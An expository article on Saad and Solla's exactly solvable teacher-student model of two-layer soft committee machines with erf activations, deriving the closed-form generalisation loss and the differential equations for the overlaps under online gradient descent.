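# Solvable teacher-student networks with erf activations and the Saad–Solla analysis of learning dynamics

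## The teacher, the student and the training procedure

Researchers use teacher-student models to study how neural networks learn. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and produces the correct answers. A second network, the student, starts from random weights and learns to reproduce those answers from examples. In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla solved a model of this kind for networks with one layer of hidden units. They showed that when the input has many dimensions, a small set of differential equations gives the student's error throughout training. Few other nonlinear networks allow such a calculation, and theorists still use the model to study why a network can seem to stop improving for a long time and then improve abruptly.

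A teacher network gives the right answer for every possible input, so one can average the student's error over all inputs instead of estimating it from a test sample. One can also compare the student's weights with the teacher's as training proceeds. Someone who trains a network on photographs can only estimate its error on photographs kept out of training, and has no correct set of weights for comparison. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) defines the teacher-student setup for any problem in which someone draws hidden parameters from a probability distribution, generates data from them, and passes on the data with some information about both steps. Results hold for the chosen teacher and may not carry over to data such as photographs, which do not come from a two-layer network with random inputs.

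An exactly solvable model of learning starts from a specific input distribution, target function, learner and training procedure (Cui, 2024, *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*). Saad and Solla made a simple choice for each.

### The two networks

An input is a list of $N$ numbers, $\boldsymbol\xi=(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N)$. Each hidden unit has its own vector of $N$ weights. It takes the dot product of this vector with the input and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function $g$ to the result. A two-layer network has a single row of hidden units between input and output.

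The student has $K$ hidden units with weight vectors $\mathbf J_1,\dots,\mathbf J_K$, and the teacher has $M$ hidden units with weight vectors $\mathbf B_1,\dots,\mathbf B_M$. In the version that Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analyse, each network simply adds up its hidden units:

$$\sigma=\sum_{i=1}^{K} g(x_i),\quad x_i=\mathbf J_i\cdot\boldsymbol\xi,\qquad\qquad \zeta=\sum_{n=1}^{M} g(y_n),\quad y_n=\mathbf B_n\cdot\boldsymbol\xi .$$

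Here $\sigma$ is the student's output and $\zeta$ the teacher's. Every weight from a hidden unit to the output is fixed at 1, so training changes only the vectors $\mathbf J_i$. This model is called the soft committee machine, after the older committee machine, which appears for example in *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks*. In the older model, each hidden unit outputs $+1$ or $-1$ and the network outputs the sign of their sum, as in a majority vote. The soft version replaces the hard thresholds with a smooth curve and drops the final sign, so that gradient descent can be used. A threshold has zero slope almost everywhere.

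The smooth curve is the error function,

$$g(x)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad g'(x)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-x^2/2}.$$

For positive $x$, $g(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $x$ of zero: 0.68 at $x=1$ and 0.95 at $x=2$. The curve is nearly straight around zero, with a slope of about 0.8, and flattens at $-1$ and $+1$. It looks much like the hyperbolic tangent, a standard activation function of the period. Saad and Solla preferred erf because its derivative is a Gaussian curve. Since the activations are also Gaussian, they could calculate every average they needed in closed form.

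Each input component $\xi_r$ is an independent random number with mean zero and variance one. Saad and Solla do not need the components to be Gaussian, because $x_i$ and $y_n$ are sums of many small terms, which the central limit theorem makes Gaussian when $N$ is large. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) uses Gaussian inputs, which makes the sums Gaussian at any $N$.

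The student's error on one input is half the squared difference between its output $\sigma$ and the teacher's output $\zeta$, $\epsilon=\tfrac12(\sigma-\zeta)^2$. The generalisation loss $\epsilon_g$ is the average of $\epsilon$ over all possible inputs. Saad and Solla give an explicit formula for it.

### Training on one example at a time

Gradient descent changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In online SGD (stochastic gradient descent, also called one-pass SGD) each step uses one fresh example, and the procedure never returns to it. Example number $\mu$ changes the weight vector of student unit $i$ by

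$$\Delta\mathbf J_i=\frac{\eta\,\delta_i}{N}\,\boldsymbol\xi,\qquad \delta_i=g'(x_i)\,\big[\zeta-\sigma\big],$$

where $\boldsymbol\xi$, $x_i$, $\zeta$ and $\sigma$ all belong to that example.

The bracket is the teacher's output minus the student's. It is the same for every student unit, so their updates differ only in the factor $g'(x_i)$, which is largest when a unit's sum is near zero and almost vanishes when the sum is far from zero, where the curve is flat. Two student units with identical weight vectors therefore receive identical updates and stay identical throughout training.

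Because the learning rate $\eta$ is divided by $N$, the student needs a number of examples proportional to $N$ before its relation to the teacher changes noticeably. A random input has a squared length of about $N$, so one step changes $x_i$ on that same input by roughly $\eta\delta_i$, which is a sizeable correction. The same step changes the dot product of $\mathbf J_i$ with a teacher vector $\mathbf B_n$ by only $\eta\delta_i y_n/N$. The natural measure of learning time is therefore $\alpha=\mu/N$. With $N=784$, the input size in the experiments of Goldt and colleagues, $\alpha=100$ means 78,400 examples.

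Fresh examples also mean that the student has no fixed training set to memorise, so its average error on the next example, before the update, is its generalisation loss. In *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla added weight decay, a standard remedy against overfitting that shrinks the weights at every step. They found no case in which it lowered the error or sped up training, and attributed this to the absence of a finite training set. Most practical training goes through the same data many times, and analysing it requires different mathematics.

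### The overlaps

A student with four hidden units and 784 inputs has 3,136 weights. The loss depends on far fewer numbers, the dot products between weight vectors, which physicists call order parameters or overlaps:

$$Q_{ik}=\mathbf J_i\cdot\mathbf J_k,\qquad R_{in}=\mathbf J_i\cdot\mathbf B_n,\qquad T_{nm}=\mathbf B_n\cdot\mathbf B_m .$$

$Q$ contains the dot products between the weight vectors of student units, $R$ those between student and teacher units, and $T$ those between teacher units. Because the input components are uncorrelated with unit variance, these overlaps are also the correlations between the hidden units' sums. Averaged over all inputs, $x_ix_k$ equals $Q_{ik}$, $x_iy_n$ equals $R_{in}$, and $y_ny_m$ equals $T_{nm}$. The sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so the overlaps fully determine their joint distribution.

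Take two student units and two teacher units, and let the teacher vectors be perpendicular and of length one. Suppose that at some point in training

$$\mathbf J_1=0.9\,\mathbf B_1+0.1\,\mathbf B_2,\qquad \mathbf J_2=0.5\,\mathbf B_1+0.5\,\mathbf B_2+0.5\,\mathbf u,$$

where $\mathbf u$ is a vector of length one perpendicular to both teacher vectors. Then

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.50\\0.50&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

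The top row of $R$ shows that student unit 1 has nearly become a copy of teacher unit 1, while the bottom row shows that student unit 2 overlaps equally with both teacher units. The entry $Q_{12}=0.50$ means that the two student units partly duplicate each other; the correlation between their sums is about 0.64. The diagonal entry $Q_{22}=0.75$ is the squared length of $\mathbf J_2$, of which only $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ comes from its components along the teacher vectors. The remaining 0.25 comes from $\mathbf u$, an input direction that does not affect the correct answer, so it only adds error. A perfect student would have $Q$ equal to the identity matrix and $R$ equal to either the identity or the identity with its rows swapped.

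$T$ stays fixed during training. $Q$ is symmetric, so the number of overlaps that change is $K(K+1)/2+KM$, which is 26 for the student with 3,136 weights and a four-unit teacher. Some papers include a factor $1/N$ in the dot products. Goldt and colleagues do so because their weight vectors have lengths of about $\sqrt N$. With this factor, $Q$, $R$, $T$ and $\eta$ take the same values as in Saad and Solla's notation.

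### Students of different sizes, and the isotropic teacher

The best the student can achieve depends on how $K$ compares with $M$. Saad and Solla distinguish three cases in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, a short account of the method.

| Case | Sizes | Best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | $K=M$ | An exact copy of the teacher, with the units in any order |
| Unrealisable | $K<M$ | An approximation, with a loss above zero |
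| Over-realisable | $K>M$ | An exact copy, with hidden units to spare |

In the over-realisable case, for example, the surplus weight vectors can shrink to zero, or two surplus units can take opposite vectors and cancel. Goldt and colleagues regard $K>M$ as a cleaner definition of an over-parameterised network than the usual comparison of the number of weights with the number of training examples, because it compares the student's size with the complexity of the task.

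Nearly all the explicit results also assume an isotropic teacher, whose weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length one, so that $T$ is the identity matrix. Assuming perpendicular vectors loses little generality, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Assuming equal lengths is more restrictive, because all teacher units then contribute equally to the output and nothing in the task favours learning one of them first. Saad and Solla find that when the lengths differ (a graded teacher), the student learns the teacher units one after another in order of importance. The choice of length one also matters because the length determines how nonlinear the task is. Much shorter teacher vectors would keep every unit in the nearly linear part of its activation function, and much longer ones would make the units act almost like thresholds.

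### Where the model came from

Physicists analysed neural networks with methods they had developed for large collections of interacting particles, which a few macroscopic quantities can describe. Cui traces the first success to Elizabeth Gardner's work on the perceptron, a network with no hidden units. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) dates the teacher-student scenario to a 1989 paper by Gardner and a co-author. The calculations that followed gave typical learning curves, some of which jumped to perfect generalisation, whereas the worst-case bounds then dominant in computer science described only smooth improvement.

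This work mostly concerned what a student looks like after fitting a given number of examples, and less how it gets there. Theorists had also studied online gradient descent but, as Freeman and Saad (1997) note, primarily its last stage, close to convergence. Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze changed that in a 1995 paper in the *Journal of Physics A*, which used differential equations for the overlaps to follow online learning. Saad and Solla took from it the soft committee machine and the observation that the length of the plateau depends on how unequal the student units are at the start.

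Saad and Solla published their own contribution the same year in several papers. *Exact Solution for On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, a four-page letter in *Physical Review Letters*, gave the equations for any number of hidden units in student and teacher. *Online Learning in Soft Committee Machines* (Saad and Solla, 1995), the nineteen-page version in *Physical Review E*, works through realisable, over-realisable and unrealisable examples. Their paper for the NIPS machine learning conference concentrated on how the learning rate affects the plateau, how large it can be before perfect learning becomes impossible, and how to reduce it late in training. It also gives an approximate formula for the final loss of a student that is too small.

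The machine learning community paid little attention to the analysis, and by the end of the 1990s physicists had largely left the subject. Interest returned about twenty years later, when Goldt and colleagues proved that Saad and Solla's 1995 equations are correct and applied them to over-parameterised students. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) builds on these equations to analyse networks that learn from another network's outputs, and *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses the overlaps to study teachers whose number of hidden units grows with the input dimension.

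### What happens during training

Saad and Solla's standard demonstration has three student units, an isotropic teacher with three units and a learning rate of 0.1. They drew the initial squared lengths $Q_{ii}$ at random between 0 and 0.5, and the other overlaps that change during training between 0 and $10^{-12}$. Two random vectors have an overlap of order $1/\sqrt N$, so values that small correspond to an input dimension of roughly $10^{24}$, and any real experiment starts with much larger overlaps.

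The loss drops fast at first. A student with all-zero weights always outputs 0 and has a loss of 0.5 against this teacher, because the output of each of the three teacher units is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, with a variance of one third. The loss soon falls to a few hundredths (0.0203 in Saad and Solla's calculation for small learning rates) as all three student vectors turn towards the sum of the three teacher vectors.

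After the initial drop in loss, the student stays on a symmetric plateau, where every student unit overlaps almost equally with every teacher unit. The loss barely changes for much longer than the initial drop lasted. The plateau is unstable, so tiny differences in the initial overlaps slowly grow.

Eventually each student unit aligns with one particular teacher unit and loses its overlap with the others, a process called specialisation. Which pairs form depends on the random start. Saad and Solla later reported a run with noisy labels in which student units 1, 2 and 3 aligned with teacher units 1, 3 and 2 respectively. After specialisation begins, the loss falls again, and without label noise it converges exponentially to zero if the learning rate is not too large. A student with fewer units than the teacher goes through similar stages, but its loss levels off above zero.

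## The generalisation loss as a formula in the overlaps

The losses of 0.5 and 0.0203 in Saad and Solla's three-unit example come from an explicit formula, without test inputs. Averaging the error over all inputs requires an integral over 784 variables when $N=784$. This integral reduces to a few arcsines because the error depends on the input only through the hidden units' activations $x_i$ and $y_n$, and because the average product of two hidden units' outputs has a simple closed form for erf.

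### From N inputs to pairs of activations

Two inputs that give the same $K+M$ activations give the same student output and the same teacher output, and so the same error, however much they differ in other respects. One can therefore average over the activations instead of the inputs. Since the activations are jointly Gaussian with the overlaps as covariances, Saad and Solla can write down their joint density:

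$$P(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^{K+M}\,|C|}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}(\mathbf x,\mathbf y)\Big),\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}Q&R\\R^{\mathsf T}&T\end{pmatrix}.$$

With four student units and four teacher units, the integral over 784 variables becomes an integral over eight. The matrix $C$ completely determines the loss, as Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022) note in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*. This is true for any activation function, because the derivation so far has not used erf.

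Multiplying out the square in the loss simplifies the integral further:

$$\epsilon_g=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\mathbb E[g(x_i)g(x_k)]+\tfrac12\sum_{n,m}\mathbb E[g(y_n)g(y_m)]-\sum_{i,n}\mathbb E[g(x_i)g(y_n)].$$

Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over inputs. The first sum is half the mean squared output of the student, the second is the same quantity for the teacher, and the third measures how much the two outputs vary together. Each term involves only two activations. The example with eight units has 36 different pairs, and one function of three numbers (two variances and a covariance) gives the average for every pair. The split into pairs relies on the squared error. With an absolute error, for instance, the eight-dimensional integral would remain.

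### The arcsine identity

Let $u$ and $v$ be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ and covariance $C_{12}$. We want $\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]$. If $C_{12}=0$, then $u$ and $v$ are independent and the average is $\mathbb E[g(u)]\,\mathbb E[g(v)]$, which is zero because $g(-x)=-g(x)$. We can therefore find the average at any other covariance by integrating its derivative with respect to $C_{12}$, starting from zero and keeping both variances fixed.

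To find this rate, write the density $p(u,v)$ as a Fourier integral, that is, as a sum of waves:

$$p(u,v)=\frac{1}{4\pi^2}\iint e^{-i(su+tv)}\,e^{-\frac12\left(C_{11}s^2+2C_{12}st+C_{22}t^2\right)}\,ds\,dt .$$

Differentiating with respect to $C_{12}$ multiplies the integrand by $-st$. Differentiating once with respect to $u$ and once with respect to $v$ multiplies it by $(-is)(-it)$, which is also $-st$. The two derivatives of $p$ are therefore equal, and integrating by parts once in each variable moves the derivatives from $p$ onto $g$:

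$$\frac{\partial}{\partial C_{12}}\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]=\iint g(u)g(v)\,\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,du\,dv=\mathbb E[g'(u)g'(v)].$$

The boundary terms vanish because $g$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ while $p$ falls to zero. Engineers call this result Price's theorem, after a 1958 paper, and *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) gives a similar Fourier derivation. Voigtlaender (2017), in *A general version of Price's theorem*, gave a fully rigorous proof that also covers functions with jumps or corners, where the ordinary derivative does not exist. He recommends using the theorem as it is used here, by starting from a covariance at which the average is easy to compute and using the derivative to find the average at other covariances.

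Here the Gaussian shape of $g'$ pays off: $g'(u)g'(v)=\frac2\pi e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2}$. Multiplying this by the Gaussian density gives another Gaussian, in which the matrix $C^{-1}+I$ takes the place of $C^{-1}$. (Here $C$ is the $2\times2$ covariance matrix of $u$ and $v$, and $I$ is the identity.) The integral of a Gaussian over the plane is a determinant:

$$\mathbb E[g'(u)g'(v)]=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det C\,\det(C^{-1}+I)}}=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I+C)}}=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+C_{11})(1+C_{22})-C_{12}^2}} .$$

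The last step is to integrate over the covariance from 0 to $C_{12}$. The integrand has the form $1/\sqrt{a^2-c^2}$, whose integral is $\arcsin(c/a)$, so

$$\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{C_{12}}{\sqrt{1+C_{11}}\,\sqrt{1+C_{22}}} .$$

If $u$ and $v$ are the same variable, they have no joint density in the plane, but the identity still holds because both sides are continuous. As a check, when $u=v$ has variance one, the right-hand side is $\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac12=\frac13$, which matches the variance already given for a teacher unit's output.

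### Where the ones under the square roots come from

A second derivation explains the terms $1+C_{11}$ and $1+C_{22}$. If a threshold unit outputs the sign of $u+z$, where $z$ is a standard normal random number, its average output over $z$ is exactly $g(u)$. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, uses this view of erf to explain why the variances add. Two erf units behave on average like two threshold units with independent noise. The noise raises the variances to $1+C_{11}$ and $1+C_{22}$ and leaves the covariance at $C_{12}$, so the argument of the arcsine is the correlation $\rho$ between the two noisy sums.

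For threshold units, the average follows from plane geometry. Two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ behave like the projections of a random point in the plane onto two directions at an angle $\theta=\arccos\rho$. The projections have opposite signs with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the average product of the signs is $1-2\theta/\pi=\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho$.

In this picture, the noise is negligible for very long weight vectors, and the argument of the arcsine approaches the cosine of the angle between them, as for the hard thresholds of the original committee machine. For very short vectors, the ones in the denominator dominate, and the average approaches $\frac2\pi C_{12}$, the value for linear units with slope $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.8$. Vectors of unit length fall between these limits.

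The same identity appears in the theory of very wide networks. In *Computing with infinite networks*, Williams calculated covariances for networks with infinitely many hidden units, random weights and fixed inputs. The teacher-student calculation has random inputs and fixed weights, but both cases lead to a pair of Gaussian variables. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (2024) proves the identity by Williams's method, which inserts a scale factor into one of the two functions and differentiates with respect to that factor. Both papers use erf$(x)$ instead of erf$(x/\sqrt2)$, which doubles every variance and covariance in the formula.

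### The three-sum formula

Inserting the identity into the three sums gives the result of Saad and Solla:

$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Bigg\{\sum_{i,k}\arcsin\frac{Q_{ik}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+Q_{kk}}}+\sum_{n,m}\arcsin\frac{T_{nm}}{\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}\sqrt{1+T_{mm}}}-2\sum_{i,n}\arcsin\frac{R_{in}}{\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}\sqrt{1+T_{nn}}}\Bigg\}.$$

The formula holds for any $K$ and $M$ and for any teacher vectors, whether or not they are perpendicular or equal in length. If the student is an exact copy of the teacher, all three sums have the same value and the loss is zero. Renumbering the student's units only changes the order of the terms, so the loss does not depend on which student unit is paired with which teacher unit.

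For a student with all weights zero, only the second sum remains. With an isotropic teacher, its off-diagonal terms vanish and each of the $M$ diagonal terms is $\arcsin\frac12=\pi/6$, so the loss is $M/6$, or 0.5 for three teacher units. A student with small random weights has a higher loss than one with zero weights, because its output varies without any relation to the teacher's. Each student unit perpendicular to all the others and to the teacher adds $\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{Q_{ii}}{1+Q_{ii}}$ to the loss. In Saad and Solla's runs, where the initial $Q_{ii}$ lie between 0 and 0.5, three such units add about 0.18 on average, so the loss starts near 0.68.

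The two-unit student from the earlier example has a loss of 0.113. Deleting the component of its second weight vector along the irrelevant direction $\mathbf u$ reduces $Q_{22}$ from 0.75 to 0.5, leaves the other overlaps unchanged, and lowers the loss to 0.067. About two fifths of this student's error therefore comes from the irrelevant direction, and the rest from mixing up the teacher's units.

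Formulas in different papers can differ by factors of two. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) omits the factor ½ from the generalisation error, so its values are twice as large for the same networks. Goldt and colleagues and Veiga and colleagues both print the average $\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]$ with a prefactor of $1/\pi$ where it should be $2/\pi$, but their final formulas for the loss are correct. Veiga and colleagues also divide each network's output by its number of hidden units.

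### One student unit and one teacher unit

With $K=M=1$ and both weight vectors of length one, $Q=T=1$, and $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The formula reduces to

$$\epsilon_g=\frac1\pi\Big\{\frac\pi6+\frac\pi6-2\arcsin\frac R2\Big\}=\frac13-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac R2 .$$

| Overlap $R$ | Angle between the vectors | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 180° | 0.667 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.333 |
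| 0.5 | 60° | 0.172 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 |

The loss is almost linear in $R$ between $R=0$ and $R=1$. Its slope changes only from $-0.32$ to $-0.37$, so a given increase in overlap lowers the loss by about the same amount anywhere in this range.

The perpendicular student's loss of 0.333 is twice the 1/6 that a student with zero weights would have. A unit-length student has a lower loss than the zero student only if $\arcsin(R/2)$ exceeds $\pi/12$, which requires $R>0.518$, or an angle with the teacher below 59°. A student whose direction is only roughly right therefore does better with a short vector. At 60°, shrinking the student's vector from length 1 to about 0.38 lowers the loss from 0.172 to 0.127.

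### How far the formula depends on Gaussian inputs

With Gaussian input components, the formula is exact for every $N$. Large $N$ matters only for predicting how the overlaps change in time.

If the input components are independent but not Gaussian, the formula is an approximation. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024), in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*, like Saad and Solla, rely on the central limit theorem here, which needs both a large $N$ and weights that spread over many inputs. Suppose each input component is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a single teacher unit has one weight of 1 and all others zero. Its activation is then always $\pm1$ and its output $\pm0.683$, so a student with zero weights has a loss of 0.233. The formula gives 0.167, and increasing $N$ doesn't reduce the difference, because the added inputs have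 zero weight. If the teacher instead has a weight of 0.5 on each of four inputs, the true loss is 0.173, within 4% of the formula.

Training can concentrate the weights. Mori and Weber cite a 2022 result of Ingrosso and Goldt that non-Gaussian inputs can cause fully connected networks to develop localised filters, which put most of their weight on a small patch of the input. However, Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are neither Gaussian nor independent, and kept a teacher network to produce the labels. The final loss of students of various sizes agreed well with the Gaussian case. That experiment compares losses only at the end of training, when the student already closely resembles the teacher, so it is a weak test of the formula earlier in training, when the loss is larger.

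### Why erf and not tanh

The reduction to pairs of activations and Price's theorem also apply to tanh, but the next step of the derivation fails. The derivative of tanh is $1/\cosh^2x$, and its product with a Gaussian density is not Gaussian, so the integral no longer reduces to a determinant. Even the average of $\tanh^2u$, with $u$ of variance one, has no known expression in elementary functions. Numerical integration gives about 0.394, while the corresponding average for erf is exactly 1/3.

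The substitution changes the units very little, since the curve $\tanh(0.8x)$, which has nearly the same slope at zero as $g$, stays within 0.04 of it everywhere. Theorists working on quite different models also use erf because its Gaussian averages have closed forms. For example, *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) adopts it for this reason in analysing a simplified version of the attention mechanism in language models.

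When the loss has no closed form, a computer can still evaluate its two-dimensional integrals quickly. But following the overlaps through training requires averages over three and four activations at every time step, which makes numerical integration very slow. Citton and colleagues avoid this integration by replacing the activation function with a truncated series of Hermite polynomials. A few other activation functions, including ReLU, also give closed forms.

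## The equations that govern learning

The loss formula gives the student's error in terms of the overlaps, so predicting the error throughout training requires knowing how the overlaps change. These changes can be derived from the weight update by taking dot products. When $N$ is large, the overlaps follow differential equations whose only unknowns are the overlaps themselves.

### From weight updates to overlap updates

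One training example changes $\mathbf J_i$ by $\eta\,\delta_i\,\boldsymbol\xi/N$. The teacher vector $\mathbf B_n$ stays fixed, so taking the dot product with it gives the change in $R$:

$$\Delta R_{in}=\frac{\eta}{N}\,\delta_i\,y_n .$$

$Q_{ik}$ is the dot product of two vectors that both change, so its change has an extra term:

$$\Delta Q_{ik}=(\mathbf J_i+\Delta\mathbf J_i)\cdot(\mathbf J_k+\Delta\mathbf J_k)-\mathbf J_i\cdot\mathbf J_k=\frac{\eta}{N}\,(\delta_ix_k+\delta_kx_i)+\frac{\eta^2}{N^2}\,\delta_i\delta_k\,\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\boldsymbol\xi .$$

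Both formulas are exact at any $N$. The last term has an extra factor of $1/N$, but it also contains $\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\boldsymbol\xi$, the squared length of the input, which is about $N$. For Gaussian inputs, $\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\boldsymbol\xi$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2N}$, or about 40 when $N=784$. Replacing $\boldsymbol\xi\cdot\boldsymbol\xi$ by $N$ makes the last term $\eta^2\delta_i\delta_k/N$, which is of the same order in $N$ as the others.

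### Why the noise averages out

These changes are random, because each depends on the example drawn. Over a short stretch of training with $N\,d\alpha$ examples, each example moves an overlap by an amount of order $1/N$. The overlaps therefore hardly change, and the successive changes act like independent draws from a single distribution. Their average parts add up to something of order $d\alpha$, whatever $N$ is. Their random parts partly cancel, so they add up to only order $\sqrt{N\,d\alpha}/N=\sqrt{d\alpha/N}$. With $N=784$ and $d\alpha=0.1$, there are 78 examples and the random part is roughly a ninth of the average part. With $N$ a hundred times larger, it is roughly a ninetieth.

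In the limit of large $N$, the overlaps are self-averaging, meaning that they follow the same curve in a single training run as they do on average over many runs. The averaged update therefore also describes the actual overlaps (*Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, 2020). Reents and Urbanczik, in *Self-Averaging and On-line Learning*, gave conditions under which this can be proved, using the fact that a large $N$ affects the overlaps much like a small step size.

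The theory predicts the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, but much of each individual weight's value remains random. A typical weight has a size of about $1/\sqrt N$, and after $\alpha N$ examples the random parts of its updates add up to about $\eta\sqrt{\alpha/N}$, which is of the same order in $N$.

### The equations of motion

One example advances the learning time $\alpha$ by $1/N$. Dividing the average changes by $1/N$ and letting $N$ grow gives the equations of Saad and Solla:

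$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_iy_n],\qquad \frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_ix_k]+\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_kx_i]+\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i\delta_k].$$

The first equation means that the overlap between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $n$ grows as long as $\delta_i$ correlates positively with the teacher unit's activation.

Signs differ between papers. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, define $\delta_i$ with the opposite sign and divide the loss by a noise variance $\sigma^2$, so their $\eta/\sigma^2$ corresponds to $\eta$ here. Goldt and colleagues give the terms linear in $\eta$ the wrong sign in the short form of the equations, but the correct sign in the expanded version in their supplement.

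### Where the η² term comes from

$R$ has no $\eta^2$ term because it is linear in the student's weights. $Q_{ii}$ is a squared length, so its $\eta^2$ term is the squared length of the update. Such a term usually vanishes as the steps become small. It remains here because a random input in $N$ dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given weight vector, so by Pythagoras each step adds its own squared length, $\eta^2\delta_i^2/N$, to $Q_{ii}$. The $N$ steps in one unit of $\alpha$ therefore add $\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i^2]$. Most of this new length lies in input directions irrelevant to the teacher. $Q_{ik}$ also has an $\eta^2$ term because the steps of two different student units lie along the same input $\boldsymbol\xi$.

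The $\eta^2$ term remains even when $N$ is large, and only a small learning rate removes it. In the gradient-flow limit, $\eta$ shrinks while the number of examples grows like $1/\eta$, so the natural time variable becomes $\eta\alpha$ and the $\eta^2$ term drops out.

For the two-unit student from the earlier example, with $R_{21}=R_{22}=0.5$ and $Q_{22}=0.75$, the second unit obeys $dQ_{22}/d\alpha\approx-0.154\,\eta+0.089\,\eta^2$. At $\eta=0.1$ the $\eta^2$ term offsets only 6% of the linear term. At $\eta\approx1.7$ the two terms would cancel, and the unit's weight vector would stop shrinking even though a third of its squared length is useless.

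### The integrals I₃ and I₄

Substituting $\delta_i=g'(x_i)[\zeta-\sigma]$ and multiplying out leaves two kinds of average:

$$I_3=\mathbb E[g'(u)\,v\,g(w)],\qquad I_4=\mathbb E[g'(u)\,g'(v)\,g(w)\,g(z)].$$

$I_3$ averages one unit's slope times an activation times another unit's output, and $I_4$ averages two slopes times two outputs. Saad and Solla label them by unit, with $i,j,k,l$ for the student and $n,m$ for the teacher, so that $I_3(i,n,j)$ means $\mathbb E[g'(x_i)\,y_n\,g(x_j)]$. In this notation the equations become

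$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta\Big\{\sum_mI_3(i,n,m)-\sum_jI_3(i,n,j)\Big\},$$

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\;&\eta\Big\{\sum_mI_3(i,k,m)-\sum_jI_3(i,k,j)\Big\}+\eta\Big\{\sum_mI_3(k,i,m)-\sum_jI_3(k,i,j)\Big\}\\&+\eta^2\Big\{\sum_{n,m}I_4(i,k,n,m)-2\sum_{j,n}I_4(i,k,j,n)+\sum_{j,l}I_4(i,k,j,l)\Big\}.\end{aligned}$$

For erf both integrals have closed forms. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the variables in the order in which they appear. Then

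$$I_3=\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{\Lambda_3}}\left(C_{23}-\frac{C_{12}C_{13}}{1+C_{11}}\right),\qquad \Lambda_3=(1+C_{11})(1+C_{33})-C_{13}^2,$$

$$I_4=\frac{4}{\pi^2\sqrt{\Lambda_4}}\arcsin\frac{\tilde C_{34}}{\sqrt{(1+\tilde C_{33})(1+\tilde C_{44})}},\qquad \Lambda_4=(1+C_{11})(1+C_{22})-C_{12}^2,$$

where, for $a$ and $b$ equal to 3 or 4,

$$\tilde C_{ab}=C_{ab}-\frac{1}{\Lambda_4}\Big[(1+C_{22})\,C_{1a}C_{1b}+(1+C_{11})\,C_{2a}C_{2b}-C_{12}\,(C_{1a}C_{2b}+C_{2a}C_{1b})\Big].$$

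Both follow from the averages already derived for the loss. For $I_3$, integration by parts with Gaussian variables gives $\mathbb E[v\,F(u,w)]=C_{12}\,\mathbb E[\partial_uF]+C_{23}\,\mathbb E[\partial_wF]$. Take $F=g'(u)g(w)$ and use $g''(u)=-u\,g'(u)$:

$$I_3=C_{23}\,\mathbb E[g'(u)g'(w)]-C_{12}\,\mathbb E[u\,g'(u)g(w)].$$

The same rule with $u$ in place of $v$ shows that the last average equals $\frac{C_{13}}{1+C_{11}}\mathbb E[g'(u)g'(w)]$. Since $\mathbb E[g'(u)g'(w)]=\frac2\pi/\sqrt{\Lambda_3}$, the formula follows.

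For $I_4$, the product $g'(u)g'(v)$ is Gaussian in $u$ and $v$, so multiplying it by the density gives another Gaussian, with a smaller covariance matrix $\tilde C$ and total weight $\frac2\pi/\sqrt{\Lambda_4}$. $I_4$ is this weight times the average of $g(w)g(z)$ under $\tilde C$, which follows from the arcsine identity. The formula for $\tilde C_{ab}$ gives the matrix entries for $w$ and $z$.

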